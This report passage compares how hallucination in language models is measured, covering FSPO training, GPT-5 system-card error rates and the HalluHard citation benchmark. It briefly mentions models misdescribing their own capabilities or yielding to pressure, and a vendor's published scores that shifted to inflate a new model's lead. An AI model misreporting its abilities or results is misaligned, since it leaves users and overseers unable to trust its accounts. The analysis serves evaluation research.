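*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), by Linxin Song and colleagues, supports this explanation. They found that standard reinforcement learning on reasoning problems cut models' refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When about a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable math problems, and the correct response was to say so, the models regained much of their tendency to refuse such questions and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. This training added no facts about the world, so the recovery must have come from selection or the expression of doubt.

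Li and Ng's own remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Each training question comes with Wikipedia passages. A small verifier compares every sentence of the model's reasoning with them and gives +1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the average of these sentence scores. Suppose the question is when the author of *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* died, and the model reasons as follows:

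| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Alfred Wegener wrote the book. | +1 |
| It first appeared in 1920. | −1 |
| Wegener died in 1930. | +1 |

The final answer, 1930, is correct, so the reward is 1 + ⅓, or 1.33. If this attempt scores better than the model's others, ordinary GRPO would make all three sentences more likely, including the false one. FSPO reverses the sign for the second sentence, so training discourages it. FSPO also encourages a true sentence within an attempt that did badly overall.

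Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on HaluEval's questions rose from 48.0%, about what guessing would give, to 83.0%. It also improved at mathematics. Some of the gain may come from learning to follow the test's instructions, because the baseline model had no such training. FSPO also did better than ordinary GRPO on both HaluEval and mathematics when trained on the same data. Its reasoning contained more supported statements at a similar length, so it didn't improve by writing less. However, all three hallucination tests used short questions, and FSPO needs suitable evidence for every training question, which is harder to provide for a biography than for a question with one answer.

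### Error rates in system cards

In the GPT-5 card's main result for long answers, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. To check answers to the public test questions, OpenAI used o3 itself, with web access, to list the claims in each answer and mark each one true, false or unsure. LongFact asks about concepts and specific objects such as people and places. The card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives the figures for long answers without web access.

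| Test without web access | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact concepts, claims with errors | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| LongFact objects, claims with errors | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| FActScore biographies, claims with errors | 3.7% | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, right answers | 55% | 54% | 44% |

The improvement looks much smaller when gpt-5-thinking is compared with GPT-4o (last column), an older model that doesn't reason before answering. GPT-4o's error rates were already close to those of gpt-5-thinking on all three long-answer tests, and slightly lower on LongFact. Much of the fivefold gain therefore came from correcting a weakness in o3. The gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 was just as wide with web access. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, error rates ranged from 0.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking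 and from 4.5% to 5.7% for o3.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's share of correct answers was only one percentage point higher than o3's, which suggests that its factual knowledge was little better. This is compatible with fewer errors in long answers, because each SimpleQA question asks for a specific fact, whereas a long answer leaves the model to select which facts to include. A model can therefore halve the errors in its biographies by selecting facts better, even if it can't answer any more questions about birthdays correctly.

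If selection explains the improvement, gpt-5-thinking's answers should contain fewer claims. The charts for the public tests don't give the number of claims, but OpenAI's chart for ordinary ChatGPT conversations gives the number of correct claims per answer. If every claim counted as either correct or incorrect, the number of incorrect ones follows from the error rate:

| ChatGPT conversations, with web access | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer | Error rate |
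|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 12.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.2 | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 1.0 | 12.9% |
| gpt-5-main | 5.9 | 0.6 | 9.6% |

Both GPT-5 models made roughly 15% fewer claims than the models they replaced. This was an improvement for gpt-5-thinking, whose answers had about 0.8 fewer false claims and 0.5 fewer true ones on average. The result was worse for gpt-5-main, the faster model without extended reasoning, whose answers lost more than two true claims for every false one. A user who values short answers might still prefer them, but gpt-5-main's lower error rate doesn't mean it gave people more correct information.

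The card doesn't isolate the effect of training against errors. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to search more effectively and to make fewer errors when answering from memory, but the model also differs from o3 in other ways. Isolating the effect would require comparing two versions of the same model that differ only in the factuality reward, as in the academic studies. The grading is also uncertain, since people agreed with OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT conversations on only 75% of claims.

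OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models, and that Astra repeated the reported error much less often. Such a test can overstate a new model's improvement, because if two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the questions that one got wrong will on average be easier for the other. How much this helped Astra depends on how many of the reported errors came from Sol.

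The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This benchmark probably doesn't measure factual accuracy. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the ratio of the two scores matches a statement elsewhere in the announcement that Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities.

The score also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's figure dropped from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, before both returned to their original values. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and settings. That is a reasonable explanation, but a few points is a large change for a score of 4.2%, and it temporarily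 increased Astra's advantage over Sol from about threefold to almost fivefold. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers quoted by Forlini, objected that the system card gives hardly any detail about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. People outside OpenAI would need that number to calculate a margin of error.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports separate tests for factual hallucinations and hallucinations about the input, as well as tests of whether the model accepts false premises or gives in to pressure. The model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Anthropic counts truthfulness as part of honesty and defines it as asserting only what the model believes to be true, which is how this report defines honesty. A model could score high on truthfulness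 in that sense and still make many sincere mistakes.

### HalluHard's stricter test

HalluHard, published in February 2026, produced far higher error rates. It contains 950 opening questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, except on the programming questions.

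Fan and colleagues tested 100 of the conversations in each of the three cited subjects and sampled up to five claims from every answer. A judging system based on GPT-5-mini looks up each source, reads web pages and PDF files in full where necessary, and picks out the passages most relevant to the claim. It then makes two checks:

1. Reference: the source exists and matches the citation.
2. Content: the source fully supports the claim.

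A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. One example is the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A checker that reads only search snippets could easily miss this error.

In programming, the judge checks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and fails the whole answer if it finds any. The averages in the last row therefore combine the share of faulty claims in the other three subjects with the share of faulty answers in programming.

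| Subject | GPT-5-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 46.9% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 87.3% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 83.8% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 41.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 64.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

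Larger and newer models generally did better, though all the models date from 2025. Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, but its error rate in programming rose slightly.

Search mainly helped the models find real sources. For questions about research, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. A claim with a faulty reference automatically fails the content check too, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the content failure rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't fully support them. With search, that share barely changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, from about 46% to 45%, but fell from 45% to about 23% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of which it couldn't open because they were PDFs, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. Part of Claude's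 advantage may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read.

### Why the figures differ so much

Without web access, GPT-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% to 3.7% of its claims on the public tests, according to OpenAI, whereas it averaged 73% on HalluHard's three cited subjects. The tests measure different things, and the second figure doesn't mean that 73% of the claims were false.

The largest difference is probably HalluHard's requirement to cite. Suppose a model without web access writes that Wegener died in Greenland in 1930 and cites page 212 of a biography. If the fact is on page 221, HalluHard can count the claim as hallucinated, because its instructions require every detail of a citation to be correct. OpenAI's test would count it as true. Remembering where a fact appeared is much harder than remembering the fact, and 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims about research had a faulty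 reference when it couldn't search. The strict rule is appropriate for a lawyer who has to file the citation, but it is a poor measure of how often a plain encyclopedic answer is wrong.

HalluHard also rejects a claim if the source supports only part of it. A true claim can fail because the model chose the wrong source. In OpenAI's test, the grader can look anywhere on the web and mark a claim "unsure". If such claims don't count as errors, an invented detail too obscure to check would lower a model's score on HalluHard but not on OpenAI's test.

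HalluHard's questions are also harder. LongFact and the FActScore biographies cover subjects that encyclopedias describe well, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. Mistakes can also carry over between answers. About 4% to 20% of the faulty references in a first answer about research, depending on the model, reappeared later in the conversation. Error rates rose with each turn in the three cited subjects but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

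Mistakes by HalluHard's judge explain much less of the gap. Two people labelled about 120 claims about research, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content checks. Even if the judge had been too strict in every disagreement, correcting it would lower the rate by only about 12 points. The sample covered ten answers in one subject, though, so the judge could be less reliable on law or medicine.

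Neither test measures how much a model leaves out. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims per answer makes it possible to compare models that write different amounts. This sampling stops long answers from dominating the total, but a model that makes only a few safe claims will still score better than one that also attempts difficult ones. Abstentions also don't count as hallucinations.

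A direct comparison would apply both standards to the same answers. Reviewers could take HalluHard's claims, remove the citations and check whether each claim is true according to any reliable source. If most of the rejected claims turned out to be true, the models' main weakness would be attribution. If most were false, the low error rates in the system cards would be due in large part to easy questions.
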